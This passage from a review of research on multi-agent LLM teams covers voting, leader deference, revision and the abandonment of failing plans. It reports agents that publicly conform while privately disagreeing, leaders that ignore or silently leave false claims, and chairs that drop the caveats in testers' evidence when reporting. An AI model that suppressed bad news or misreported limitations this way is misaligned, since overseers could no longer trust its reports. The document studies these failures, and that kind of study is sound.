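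Most of these experiments also gave every agent the same question and no private facts, so discussion had little to add. In agent teams, one member often has evidence the others lack. If only the tester has seen the failures, the others will vote without that evidence if the vote comes before any discussion. A sensible procedure would be to share the test results without anyone's verdict, collect private votes, and open a debate only if the votes differ. Every agent would then see the evidence before voting, and the votes would record opinions the agents formed before hearing each other's. No experiment covered here tested that exact sequence.

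A team that discusses a plan until everyone agrees needs a default for when they don't. Suppose three independent agents each wrongly favour continuing with probability 0.3. If the team needs unanimity to stop, it continues with probability 1 − 0.7³, or 0.657, about three times the rate under majority rule. If it needs unanimity to continue, the probability is only 0.027. However, the second rule also stops many good plans. If each agent rightly favours continuing with probability 0.7, the team continues only 34% of the time. The choice of default can therefore matter more than the choice between voting and consensus.

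### From fixed answers to a running plan

Almost all of this evidence comes from tasks with fixed answers. Asch's lines, the multiple-choice benchmarks, the two-step factual questions and the card puzzles each have one correct solution, and the programs in Pitre's debates were judged by hidden tests. The word game has no correct answer. None of these tasks involves a plan that runs over several decisions while the team commits more resources and gets new results. Among the team experiments so far, only Barkett's investment task involves deciding whether to put more into an earlier choice.

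The difference matters because a team has more than one chance to stop a running plan. Suppose three agents vote by majority on a failing plan at three successive stages, and each wrongly favours continuing with probability 0.6. If they judge afresh and independently at each stage, the plan survives all three reviews with probability 0.648³, or about 27%. If the first verdict settles the later ones, it survives with probability 64.8%. The figures for a single agent are similar, at 22% and 60%. Losing the fresh reviews therefore raises the plan's chance of survival far more than voting does at any one stage.

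## When agents defer to a leader, and when the leader filters errors

When a leader has the final decision, the team's error rate is the leader's own, altered by advice. Here *q* is the chance that the leader wrongly favours continuing a failing plan before it hears from anyone. Let *r* be the chance that a subordinate who knows the bad news reports it, *u* the chance that the leader then changes its mind, and *h* the chance that bad advice talks the leader out of a correct decision to stop. Then

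P(team continues) = *q*(1 − *r* × *u*) + (1 − *q*)*h*.

Suppose *q* is 0.6, *r* is 0.8, *u* is 0.5 and *h* is 0.1. The team then continues 40% of the time, while a majority vote of three agents with the same lean would continue about 65% of the time. If subordinates report the bad news only 20% of the time, the team continues 58% of the time. If they report it as often as before but the leader acts on only 10% of reports, the team continues 59% of the time. Subordinates therefore help little unless they report bad news often and the leader often acts on it.

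### Why a stable leader helps a team settle

Koçak, Levinthal and Puranam (2023), in *The Dual Challenge of Search and Coordination for Organizational Adaptation*, simulated teams of simple learners to see how influence affects a search. In their basic model, seven agents repeatedly choose among seven options. One option is worth 1, and the others have random values that are usually lower and never change. The payoff from an option also depends on how many others choose it:

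payoff = *v* × [1 − χ(1 − *F*)].

Here *v* is the option's value, *F* is the share of the other agents that chose it, and χ measures how much coordination matters. If χ is 0, an agent receives *v* whatever the others do. If χ is 1, an agent that chooses an option alone receives nothing.

Each agent starts with random ratings of the options. Every round then has three steps:

1. Each agent chooses an option, usually one that it rates highly.
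2. It averages the payoff into its rating of that option.
3. It mixes its ratings with the average of the other agents' ratings, giving its own a weight of *w*.

In a flat team, *w* is 0.5 for everyone. In a hierarchical team, the leader has a *w* of 1, so it learns only from its own payoffs, while everyone else stays at 0.5. The leader has no more information than the others and can't give orders. For comparison, the simulation includes a "crowd" in which every agent has a *w* of 1, so no agent influences another.

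The flat team did best when coordination did not matter. When it did, the hierarchical team earned the most over the first 50 rounds, but the crowd overtook it in the long run.

Koçak and colleagues explain this with two properties of beliefs. Similarity is how closely the agents' ratings match. Resolution is the gap between an agent's highest and lowest ratings, so an agent with low resolution has no clear favourite. Suppose one agent rates option A at 0.9 and option B at 0.1, and another agent has the opposite ratings. If they influence each other equally, both end up at 0.5 for each option. They now agree perfectly, but neither has a preference, so they keep switching. If the first agent is the leader, it stays at 0.9 and 0.1 while the other moves to 0.5 for each. The leader keeps choosing A, so the follower is rewarded only when it tries A and can soon learn to choose it.

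A team that settles quickly can get stuck on an inferior option, which Koçak and colleagues call entrapment. Suppose the whole team has settled on an option worth 0.6. If χ is 1, an agent that tries the best option alone receives nothing, so the best option looks worthless. Even if χ is 0.5, the agent receives only 0.5, which is still less than 0.6. No agent gains by switching first, even though the team would earn more if everyone switched together. Agents still explore a little, so an entrapped team eventually escapes, but the delay lowers its total earnings.

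The simulated leader worked best when it ignored its colleagues completely. Letting even one subordinate influence it as an equal sharply reduced performance. But hierarchical teams did much worse when the researchers stopped the leader from learning from results.

This condition is easy to break in an LLM team. The simulated leader saw its own payoffs, but a leader agent often learns about failed tests only from its subordinates' reports, so if it ignores the reports, it also ignores the test results. Agachan and colleagues also point out that, unlike the simulated agents, LLM agents usually write in turn on a shared record rather than influencing one another simultaneously, and may comply with a leader without changing their beliefs. The model also gives each option a fixed value, so it can show how a team settles on a mediocre plan but not how it responds when a good plan turns bad.

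### Deference to authority

Deference becomes an error when an adviser's status leads an agent to choose a different action from the one the evidence favours. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for this in a simulated clinical pipeline in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*. Once they added an authority cue, agents later in the pipeline consistently overrode plans that met the relevant standards and adopted the authority's position. In several cases the later safeguards also failed, because agents treated the authority's view as final and did not recheck the evidence.

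*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) reports that the strength of an authority made no significant difference to how many agents publicly opposed a policy they privately disagreed with. The experiment covered 100 scenarios, such as a chief executive ordering staff back to the office five days a week. In each, 16 of 20 agents privately opposed the policy and four supported it. The authority behind the policy had five levels, from a weak signal among peers to a mandate from the top. Across eight models, 64% to 94% of the opponents failed to oppose the policy in public.

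The two results are compatible because the experiments made different comparisons. Huang and colleagues added an authority where there had been none. YS compared weaker and stronger authorities in scenarios that already put heavy pressure on dissenters. The prompts gave them reasons to think they were in the minority and told them they wanted to fit in and not be "the difficult one". Most agents already conformed, so a stronger authority could add little. Even without the supposed consensus and the wish to fit in, conformity ranged from 52% to 92%.

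The authority's role also differed. In the clinical pipeline, the authority's position gave later agents an answer they could adopt for the case they were handling, whereas in YS's discussions the authority supported a general policy that the agents discussed without having to make a decision. Each authority level also had its own 20 scenarios, so differences between the policies could have hidden a modest effect. A better test would use the same cases at every authority level and include a version with no authority.

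YS counted a neutral statement as conformity, which suits the question of failing plans because a tester that privately expects failure but says something neutral has not reported the bad news. After one agent voiced serious concerns and asked whether anyone else shared them, opposition seldom rose much. It rose by more than 30 percentage points in at most 26% of scenarios for seven of the models, and in 48% for GPT-4o.

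A title may also affect the agent that holds it. In *Belief in Authority* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), two agents spent 12 turns discussing which of two pieces of writing was better. One agent was called "General Public", and the other had one of nine titles, such as judge, leader or expert. The researchers chose a task without a clear right answer so that the agents would not agree simply because both had found it. They measured how often the "General Public" agent's choice matched the titled agent's first choice.

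When one DeepSeek R1 agent had the title "Leader", agreement on one set of examples rose from 81.3% at the first turn to 96.3% by the fourth, and then changed little. Agreement between GPT-4o agents rose less, from 62.5% to 68.8%, partly because the titled agent often scored the two texts equally and the untitled agent did not follow these neutral verdicts. When the titled agent favored one text, GPT-4o's agreement rose by about 29 to 36 points on average.

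Choi and colleagues took conversations between two untitled agents and changed only the second agent's title, to separate the title's effect from that of the arguments. On the same examples, the second GPT-4o agent's first choice matched the first agent's opening choice 91.3% of the time without a title, 70.0% as "Leader" and 53.8% as "Judge". The title mainly made its holder less likely to agree with the first speaker.

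This resembles the stable leader in Koçak's simulation and carries the same risk. Calling the planner a leader could make it less likely to abandon its plan, even if the coder and tester treat it no differently. As with directive human leaders, asking the planner to withhold its opinion until the coder and tester have reported might help, since neutral leaders attracted no followers here.

### What leaders do with reports

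Reports of bad news from subordinates help only if the leader uses them. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, wrote the subordinates' material in advance, changed parts of it, and recorded how the senior agent's output changed. Eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, played senior roles in tasks based on the public records of three institutions.

The first task used 118 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Each paper had three vague reviews that opposed the conference's actual decision and one detailed review that supported it. An area-chair agent read the paper, the reviews and the reply to them, then made a recommendation. A program-chair agent read the same material and made the final decision. The program chair sided with the vague majority in 48% of cases. The rate ranged from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 71% for GLM-5.3.

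Agents that saw only the paper disagreed with the conference 31% of the time, so the reviews account for only about 17 of the 48 points of disagreement. The conference may also have been wrong about some papers. But chairs followed larger majorities more often. On a subset of 30 papers and four models, they followed two-to-one majorities in 28% of cases, three-to-one majorities in 53% and four-to-one majorities in 62%.

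Listing the chair's duties in its prompt, including a duty to overrule recommendations that merely counted votes, reduced how often chairs followed the majority from 48% to 28%. It also reduced how often they followed a detailed majority that agreed with the real decision, from 99% to 91%. In the experiment by Qu's team, telling peers to think independently had a similar drawback.

The second level of leadership added almost no check. The program chair agreed with the area chair in 933 of 944 cases, and in 891 of 939 when the prompt listed the program chair's duties. Adding a second leader above the first may therefore give a team few extra chances to stop a failing plan.

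Leaders did much better with errors they could check. In a task based on US Supreme Court cases, Xie and colleagues planted a false procedural fact in one side's argument and left the official record correct. Judge agents repeated the falsehood as fact in only 2.9% of 3,832 rulings, although they may have remembered some of the cases rather than checked the record. But they named and rejected the error in only 9% of rulings by default, and in 25% when the prompt listed their duties. In an agent team, a leader that silently ignores a false claim leaves it in the shared record, where other agents can use it.

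In the third task, a committee chair wrote a report from evidence to a UK parliamentary inquiry. Two of the witnesses' claims each came with two limitations, such as a small sample. When chairs cited one of these claims, they left out both limitations 47% of the time, or 33% when the prompt listed their duties. Human annotators disagreed widely about what counted as leaving them out, so these rates are more useful for comparing models than as absolute figures. A lead agent that made the same omission could report that a repair works when the tester had said it works only on small inputs.

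The study had no flat teams for comparison, so it measures how well leaders use reports but not whether having a leader causes the failures. The subordinates also could not answer questions or argue further for their views.

Huang and colleagues let the subordinates talk, but their moderator still tended to side with the majority. Ten agents debated how to fix a faulty phone. Analysts who had read customer reviews wanted to slow the processor, while engineers who had examined the logs wanted a software patch, which was the correct solution. With seven analysts and three engineers, a moderator that initially favoured the patch turned against it in all four runs. With seven engineers and three analysts, a moderator that began with the wrong solution switched to the right one in three of four runs. The samples are tiny, but a leader that behaves this way mostly passes on the majority's view.

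### Less noise, more bias

A leader's prompt can also change how much evidence the leader requires before acting. *Consistent but Biased* (Bai, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used seven agents to simulate a spine surgery department discussing 20 published cases of degenerative cervical myelopathy, in which wear in the neck compresses the spinal cord. Every run used the same case reports and risk assessments. The researchers changed only the prompts of the chair, which made the decision, and the deputy, which advised. The chair had either no persona or a consultative, autocratic or avoidant one, with rules for how to behave.

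| Chair's persona | Decided to operate now | Planned surgery, now or later | Same decision in all three runs of a case | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| Consultative | 52% | 100% | 40% | 25% |
| Autocratic | 93% | 100% | 85% | 81% |
| Avoidant | 2% | 88% | 90% | 86% |

The autocratic and avoidant chairs were more consistent mainly because each made the same decision nearly every time. If 93% of all decisions are to operate now, three decisions drawn at random will all agree about 81% of the time. Bai and colleagues describe this as trading noise (scatter among decisions that should agree) for bias (a shift in one direction). They measured bias relative to the chair without a persona, because the published treatment was one team's choice and not a standard of correctness.

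The trade could prolong a failing plan. Suppose a leader reviews such a plan three times, deciding independently each time. If the leader favours continuing 57% of the time, the plan survives all three reviews about 19% of the time. At 93%, it survives about 80% of the time. Requests for more tests could also prolong a failing plan if the project continues by default. The avoidant chair ordered 5.1 tests per run, compared with 2.8 for the chair without a persona.

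One patient was a 75-year-old man whose walking had worsened for two years. He had a compressed spinal cord and signs of hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain that could also affect his walking. The chair without a persona reached a different decision in each of three runs. The autocratic chair chose the same neck operation every time and never mentioned the hydrocephalus. The real surgeons had also operated on his neck first, but his walking kept getting worse, and they later treated the hydrocephalus.

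More objections did not necessarily change the decision. The deputy raised 3.4 objections per run to the chair without a persona and 6.2 to the consultative chair, yet the two chairs decided to operate about equally often. The deputy raised only 1.0 objection per run to the autocratic chair, but its prompt had told it to soften its disagreement. When the researchers described only the personalities and gave no rules, the deputy raised 3.0, close to the 3.4 for the chair without a persona. Even so, the autocratic chair decided to operate now in 77.5% of runs.

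The autocratic chair with rules left 72% of all warning signs unaddressed, compared with 50% for the chair without a persona. But when the software gave the chair a list of the signs relevant to the decision, even the autocratic chair acted on 76% of them. Sending failed tests directly to the leader as items it must answer may therefore work better than leaving them in a long transcript.

### Training a leader to overrule its team

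In *How to Train a Leader*, Estornell, Ton and colleagues (2025) trained the leader instead of relying on prompts. Three untrained agents each propose a solution, and the leader reads all three and writes its own answer. The agents can then use that answer to revise their solutions. The leader doesn't have to choose among the proposals, so it can be right when all three are wrong.

During training, the leader writes several answers to each problem and receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus a reward for correct formatting. Training raises the probability of answers that score above the average for that problem. If one answer in four is right, the right answer scores 0.75 above the average and the wrong ones 0.25 below it. If every answer is right, none scores above the average, and the leader learns nothing about solving the problem.

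Estornell and colleagues trained the leader only on problems that the agents solved less than 75% of the time, so copying its team often failed. They also trained it on solutions that begin with a plausible mistake and then change course, though this typically added only 1 to 2 percentage points.

Teams with a trained leader outperformed single agents and other team designs on tests of reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge. The trained leader also did better alone, so some of the gain may come from better problem solving rather than better judgment of advice. Comparing its recovery and breakage rates with those of an untrained leader would help separate the two. The method needs problems with known answers, but a team often learns whether it should have dropped a plan only after it has spent the money.

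### Containing a shared error or causing one

Suppose a leader's subordinates all misread the same third of failing plans and judge the rest correctly. A vote among them would continue 33% of failing plans. Suppose also that the leader is built on a different model and misjudges 30% of the failing plans the subordinates misread and 30% of those they judge correctly.

| How the leader treats disagreement | Plans the subordinates misread | Plans they judge correctly | All failing plans |
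|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 30% continue | 30% continue | 30% continue |
| Gives way half the time, whoever is right | 65% | 15% | 32% |
| Accepts 80% of correct objections and 20% of mistaken ones | 44% | 6% | 19% |

The leader that defers to its subordinates half the time does slightly worse than it would without advice, because it blocks some of their shared errors but adopts others. To do much better than a vote, a leader has to make different mistakes from its subordinates and recognise which objections are sound. A leader built on the same model and given the same misleading summary would probably misread the same plans, so letting it overrule the others would rarely help.

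When subordinates judge a plan correctly but cannot change the decision, the leader is the only source of error. In the example, the leader that ignores advice continues 30% of the plans that a vote would always have stopped. If a leader can disregard subordinates' reports of failure, the team may also need someone else with the right to stop the plan.

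## What happens when a leader sends work back or reopens a decision

A leader that rejects a piece of work can ask for a better version or a different approach, and neither request is an order to stop. For example, "fix the failing test" tells the coder to revise the work under the current plan, while "find another way to do this" reopens the choice of plan.

Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, works out which response is best for a single agent whose plan breaks partway through. Repair keeps most of the plan, replanning starts again from the present state, and abandoning takes the best alternative. The choice depends on the depth of the damage, which is the share of the remaining steps that failed or rely on a step that did. Suppose replanning is worth 5, which is 10 for the new plan, minus 4 for making it and 1 for disrupting people who relied on the old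 one. If repair is worth 10 minus 10 times the depth, the agent should repair when less than half of the remaining steps are affected and replan when more are. If the best alternative is worth 6, the agent should never replan. It should repair up to a depth of 40% and abandon the plan beyond that.

A leader can easily underestimate how many later steps depend on a failed one. In a ten-step plan where each step relies on the one before, a failure at a random step means rechecking 5.5 steps on average, including the failed one. If the same steps form two separate chains of five, the average is 3. A leader that sees one bad step may therefore ask for a small fix when the team needs a new plan.

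Tewari also shows that an agent can be right to keep a plan it would not choose if it were starting over, because changing course has drawbacks. But his model has no leader, so it cannot predict what agents will do when a leader sends work back or reopens a decision.

### Laptop reports with and without forced revision

Agachan and colleagues had two teams, one flat and one hierarchical, write business reports on 43 gaming laptops. The teams' managers differed mainly in whether they could force a revision. A researcher gathered specifications and customer reviews, an analyst looked for patterns, a writer drafted the report and a critic reviewed it. Each team wrote one report per laptop, and five language models scored all 86 reports from 1 to 5.

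| Average per report | Flat team | Hierarchical team |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness score | 4.72 | 4.62 |
| Conciseness score | 4.18 | 3.98 |
| Hedging words per 1,000 words | 3.30 | 5.03 |
| Length in words | 1,036 | 1,046 |
| Tokens used by the team | 49,370 | 74,781 |

The flat team's reports scored higher on usefulness, by an average of less than a tenth of a point. The effect size (*d*), which is this average divided by the standard deviation of the gaps within pairs of reports, was 0.42. The hierarchical reports contained 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could", or about two more per report. They also took 51.5% more tokens to produce.

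The extra hedging appeared during revision. The hierarchical writer's first draft had about as many hedging words as the flat team's report and did not differ detectably in length or variety of vocabulary. In the 31 runs where the writer wrote a second draft, hedging rose from 3.5 to 5.4 words per 1,000. In the median revision, 88% of the words in the new draft came from the old one in the same order, and even the most heavily revised draft kept about half.

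Agachan and colleagues conclude that a writer ordered to revise softens its claims without reconsidering the analysis. If a planner responded the same way, it would return the same failing plan with more warnings, and the team would continue with it.

The experiment does not directly test persistence in failing plans. None of the reports was a failing plan, the teams received no evidence that they should drop their analysis, and the manager could not cancel the project. The manager also seldom asked for a new analysis, and the analyst worked again after the first draft in only two of the 43 hierarchical runs. The manager had instructions to name specific flaws for the worker to fix, so a writer that keeps most of its draft may simply be doing what the manager asked.

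### Softening without a manager

The flat team never revised its reports, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of a manager's authority from the effect of revising. A peer's request to revise might have had the same effect.

*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found similar softening with no manager present. Models rewrote 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. They added almost no unsupported qualifications when asked only to polish the text, more when asked for scientific accuracy, and the most when asked to address concerns a reviewer might raise. The wording of a request may therefore matter at least as much as the rank of the agent that makes it.

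Some models also retract claims. After reviewing its own paragraph once, GPT-6-astra retracted 25% of the original authors' claims, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 5.5. Two PhD students compared some of GPT-6-astra's rewrites with the full papers and found that its retractions mostly corrected overstatements, although most of the qualifications it added were redundant. In the main rewriting test, GPT-5.4, one of the models in the laptop teams, retracted less than 1% of claims, compared with 8% for GPT-6-astra. A team with a newer model as its writer might therefore reconsider more than the laptop teams did.

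### How certain the loss of quality is

The increase in hedging comes from a word count, but the loss of quality is based on scores from five model judges, who often disagreed. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), was between 0.22 and 0.30 for usefulness and between 0.08 and 0.17 for clarity of writing. They agreed more on which team's reports were better. All five gave the flat team's reports higher average scores for usefulness, and four of the five did so for clarity. However, the clarity result is no longer statistically significant if any one of three of the judges is left out.

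Two people also compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which team had written which. They chose the flat team's report in 21 of the 39 comparisons that were not ties, close to an even split. One chose it in 14 of 20 pairs, and the other in 7 of 19.

The model judges may also have been reacting to style. *Style over Substance?* (2026) tested three LLM reviewers on 504 papers and found that they consistently gave lower scores to versions with more hedging. AI reviewers gave higher scores to Liao and colleagues' rewrites, but human readers found those rewrites harder to read. A lower score from a model is therefore weak evidence that a report would be less useful to a person.

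Each revision was associated with a clarity score 0.14 points lower, but managers chose which drafts to send back and probably sent back weak ones more often. Excluding three runs in which the manager requested a third revision, which the software blocked, halves the figure. In the 11 runs where the manager sent nothing back, reports from hierarchical teams scored slightly higher than those from flat teams, though the difference could easily be chance. Comparing drafts within a run avoids much of the bias in which drafts were revised. The researchers could trace the hedging directly to revision this way, but not the loss of quality, because the judges never scored the first drafts.

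### A wrong vote under two controllers

Kwak studied a leader's power to reopen a decision. The leader is a controller, a set of software rules, so it is easy to see exactly which instructions it gave and when. Three agents first answer a question independently. The controller then accepts answers, asks agents to revise them, or tells agents to explore another line of reasoning. Every controller tested starts from the same first answers, so any difference in results comes from what happens afterwards.

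The accept-or-revise controller accepts answers that match the majority and tells any other agent to revise. It ends the discussion once two agents agree. The reopening controller tells all three agents to explore whenever their answers differ, or when their answers agree but their reasons seem to conflict. Otherwise it behaves like the accept-or-revise controller.

In one case, the agents had to judge "making people do things they don't care to do" after someone's partner had dragged them to a film. They could answer that this was acceptable, depended on the context, or was unacceptable, and the correct label was "unacceptable". They first voted two to one for a wrong answer. The reopening controller's column shows what Kwak reports, and the other column follows from the accept-or-revise controller's rules.

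| Step | Accept or revise | Reopen |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | Unacceptable, acceptable, acceptable | The same |
| What triggers the order | Two agents agree | The agents are split |
| Order | Accept the two matching answers and tell the first agent to revise | Tell all three agents to explore |
| Second answers | None, because two matching answers end the discussion | Unacceptable, depends on context, unacceptable |
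| Final answer | Acceptable (wrong) | Unacceptable (correct) |

In a team of three, any 2–1 vote ends the accept-or-revise discussion before the dissenter can respond. The order to revise therefore almost never took effect on Kwak's main questions, so the results on those questions are closer to a test of voting than of revision.

Kwak tested three open-weight models on four sets of questions, for 12 combinations in total. The questions covered common sense and general facts, likely explanations of events, social norms, and a mixture of these. The table gives the average results.

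| | Wrong initial majorities repaired | Correct initial majorities spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Flat discussion | 7.5% | 2.1% |
| Accept or revise | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Reopen | 14.0% | 4.1% |

The accept-or-revise controller almost always kept the initial majority's answer. On the questions about explanations, for example, it did so every time with all three models. The reopening controller fixed more wrong answers but also made more correct ones wrong. At these rates, reopening beats a simple vote only if the initial majority is wrong more than about 23% of the time.

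### When reopening helped

The reopening controller was significantly more accurate than flat discussion in only one of the 12 combinations. In that combination, teams built on Llama 4 Scout answered questions about social norms correctly 51.3% of the time with the controller and 43.3% with flat discussion. The initial majority was wrong in 172 of 300 runs. The controller corrected 49 of these, but it also changed 23 of the 128 correct majorities to wrong answers.

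Most wrong majorities stayed wrong even though the controller often reopened the discussion. In a case about talking back to a parent, the three agents gave three different answers, one of them correct. After the controller reopened the discussion, all three settled on the wrong answer, "depends on context". In another case, about feeding leftovers to pets against a vet's advice, all three began with the correct answer. The controller detected conflict in their reasons and reopened the question, and all three changed to the same wrong answer.

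Kwak concludes that reopening helps only when the initial majority is often wrong, the team can find the right answer, and flat discussion would not find it. Other tests each lacked one of these conditions. On two sets of difficult language questions, the majority was usually right, so there was little to repair. On disputed moral questions from an internet forum, Llama's initial majority was wrong 61% of the time, but neither flat discussion nor reopening repaired more than about 2% of the errors. On competition mathematics, the majority was wrong 40% of the time and the errors were repairable, but flat discussion repaired 41% of them and reopening only 28%.

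The positive evidence comes from only one model on one type of question, and Kwak presents the three conditions as a hypothesis. He also found that the reopening controller's advantage in repairing errors predicted its gain in accuracy well across 24 settings. Part of that correlation is arithmetic, because repaired errors are one of the two components of the gain.

The social-norm questions have a further weakness, because Kwak removed every item whose correct label was "acceptable" but still let agents give that answer. An agent that switched from "acceptable" to another label therefore left an answer that was always wrong for one that might be right. If the two remaining labels were equally common, guessing between them would be right half the time, about as often as the reopening controller was. Timing does seem to have mattered, because a version that reopened discussions at random scored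 47.7%, against 51.7% for the controller in the same set of runs. But reopening may still have mainly moved agents away from "acceptable".

An LLM leader may do worse than a fixed rule. Kwak also tried an LLM coordinator that could give the agents any guidance and decide when to stop. In the one combination where the reopening rule helped, teams with this coordinator were right 45.3% of the time, compared with 51.3% under the rule. With the Gemma model, the coordinator left accuracy 5.7 to 8.3 points below the initial vote on all four sets of questions.

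### Revising with and without a check

Revision did help on Kwak's mathematics questions, where agents disagreed often enough for revision orders to take effect. Removing the controller's right to order revisions lowered accuracy by 8 points for both Llama and Gemma. Reworking a mathematics problem often exposes errors, so revision partly checks the answer. Flat discussion was still more accurate than the accept-or-revise controller with all three models.

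A second attempt is less dependable when an agent has no new information. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, asked five LLMs and a group of people to reconsider their answers without further information. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, the models' accuracy barely changed, while people's rose by 6%. When the task was to estimate a film review's rating, every model's error grew by 5% to 29%, while people's average error fell by 18%.

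Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, found that revision had larger effects, both good and bad, across 29 open-weight models. It raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics problems by 25.5 points, even though it made 19.1% of the initially correct answers wrong. Sending work back can therefore improve accuracy on average even if nobody checks the revisions, but a leader with no way to check them cannot tell which answers have improved.

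Revision is more useful when the feedback identifies the fault. *DecompGym* (2026) tests agents on designing algorithms that break a problem into smaller parts. Of 119 cases in which the first attempt failed, agents solved 94 with a single retry based on reflection over the failure and 67 with a fresh attempt. The advantage of reflection was greatest when a check had rejected the agent's method, but it nearly disappeared once agents had ten attempts. The agents that reflected also received their previous program, which may explain part of the advantage.

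Reopening a whole task also tends to fail when nobody knows what went wrong. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied 536 failed runs by three multi-agent systems. The researchers tried rerunning the task from the start, asking the system to reflect on its failed output, and adding a critic. None of these methods repaired more than 6.9% of the failures within three attempts. When the researchers replayed a run up to a suspected faulty step and gave the system evidence about the fault there, a single attempt repaired 20.2%.

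A leader that asks for a new attempt must also decide how much of the old one the agent should see. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models this choice using figures for coding agents, whose attempts succeed 76.1% of the time in a clean context and 11.3% of the time when an earlier failure is still in the context. In the model, an agent with three attempts succeeds at least once in 98.6% of cases if it starts clean each time, and in 81.2% if earlier failures remain in its context.

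The 98.6% figure is probably too optimistic, because the calculation assumes clean attempts are independent. In Luan and colleagues' experiment, a full rerun reproduced the original failure 68% of the time. A sensible compromise would be to clear the old transcript but pass on a short diagnosis of the fault. This would keep the feedback that helped in *DecompGym* while removing the failed steps that might lead the agent to fail in the same way.

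### Ending a failing plan

In the earlier example, a team needs 4 more units to finish a plan that has a 20% chance of success and returns 10 units if it succeeds. Suppose the leader orders a revision that uses 1 more unit. The revision is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success above 50%, because the expected return must now exceed 5 units. A revision that only adds caveats leaves the chance at 20% and increases the expected loss from 2 units to 3.

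Reopening is more promising, but its value depends on how often it changes the decision. Suppose a leader oversees 100 plans. Half are failing plans worth −2 each, and half are sound plans worth +2 each, as in the earlier cases with a 20% and a 60% chance of success. In this example, the initial majority in every team wants to continue, and a check, such as a set of tests, flags 80% of the failing plans and 10% of the sound ones. The first three rows below use Kwak's average rates, which come from questions rather than plans.

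| Leader's policy | Failing plans stopped | Sound plans stopped | Gain in units, before the leader's costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or revise | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Reopen every plan | 7 | 2 | 10 |
| Reopen only flagged plans | 5.6 | 0.2 | 11 |
| Stop every flagged plan | 40 | 5 | 70 |

Without a check, the leader in this example does best by reopening every plan, provided each reopening loses less than a tenth of a unit. Stopping every plan would gain nothing, because the value lost with the sound plans would cancel the gain from stopping the failing ones. An order to revise changes almost no decisions.

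A leader that can check the work achieves about the same gain as one that can't, while reopening fewer than half as many plans. The gain is far larger if the leader can stop the flagged plans itself, because a team usually repeats its decision when a plan is reopened.

Stopping looks better in these figures because they are based on a fairly accurate check and no way to repair a flagged plan. If the check also identifies the fault, and a repair that takes little work would make success likely, revising the plan can be better than stopping. If the check flags sound plans as often as failing ones, stopping flagged plans has no benefit.

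Agachan and colleagues argue that a manager should have the right to force revision only when it can verify something. Their experiment does not show that verification makes this right useful, because 85 of the 86 reports stated every product specification correctly, which left almost no checkable errors to correct. Support for their advice comes mainly from the studies of feedback and targeted repair.

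A check is also worth running only if its result could change the leader's order. Tewari makes this point about measuring damage. If the leader is already sure the damage is too deep to repair, it should replan or abandon without further diagnosis.

Even a leader that judges the situation well may not improve the outcome. *Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (2026) tested controllers that judged whether an agent should continue, investigate, recover or abandon the task. The controllers raised the agent's costs without raising its success rate.

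## How errors spread or are caught in longer team tasks

In a long task, later work builds on earlier work, so one early error can spoil everything that follows. If each of 20 steps has a 2% chance of introducing an error, a third of runs will contain at least one. If another agent catches 70% of these errors before anyone builds on them, only 11% of runs will contain an uncaught error. But if that agent copies an error into its next instruction, two agents treat it as fact. In a team with a failing plan, the error might be a planner's note that the tests passed, when the tester saw them fail.

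### Leaders and peers on six kinds of task

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but Anthropic retired one before the last two benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design. The teams worked as follows:

- **Independent:** three agents work alone, and software joins their outputs without comparing them.
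- **Centralised:** an orchestrator divides the work among three agents and combines their results, over at most five rounds.
- **Decentralised:** three agents debate for three rounds and settle on a common answer.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the agents, who can also send one another some messages.

The centralised team is leader-led and the decentralised team is flat. The independent team is not a flat discussion group, because its members never exchange a message, and it does not even vote. A leader-led team that beats it has not beaten a team of equals. The fair comparison is between the centralised and decentralised teams:

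| Task | One agent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (+80.8%) | 60.9% (+74.5%) |
| Sequential planning | 56.8% | 28.2% (−50.3%) | 33.2% (−41.5%) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% (−1.2%) | 66.4% (+5.6%) |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% (+0.2%) | 34.7% (+9.2%) |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 50.6% (−3.1%) | 49.4% (−5.4%) |

The figures are average success rates, with the change relative to one agent in brackets. The kind of task mattered far more than the kind of team. The flat team did better on three of these benchmarks and the leader-led team on two, by at most about 5 percentage points. On the sixth benchmark, which used command-line tasks, the leader-led team succeeded 27.8% of the time, compared with 34.4% for a single agent.

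Financial analysis suits a team because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations. The planning benchmark, which involves crafting objects in Minecraft, does not divide this way. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall. A team with a leader gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, although only the crafting needed doing. The messages between them took up budget that a single agent would have used for reasoning.

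Kim and colleagues report that they gave every design the same budget, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per task, but their efficiency figures cast some doubt on this. Single agents achieved about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as centralised teams, though their overall success rates were almost equal, so the centralised teams must have used about three times as many tokens. This discrepancy affects the comparison with a single agent more than the comparison between the two kinds of team, which were similarly efficient.

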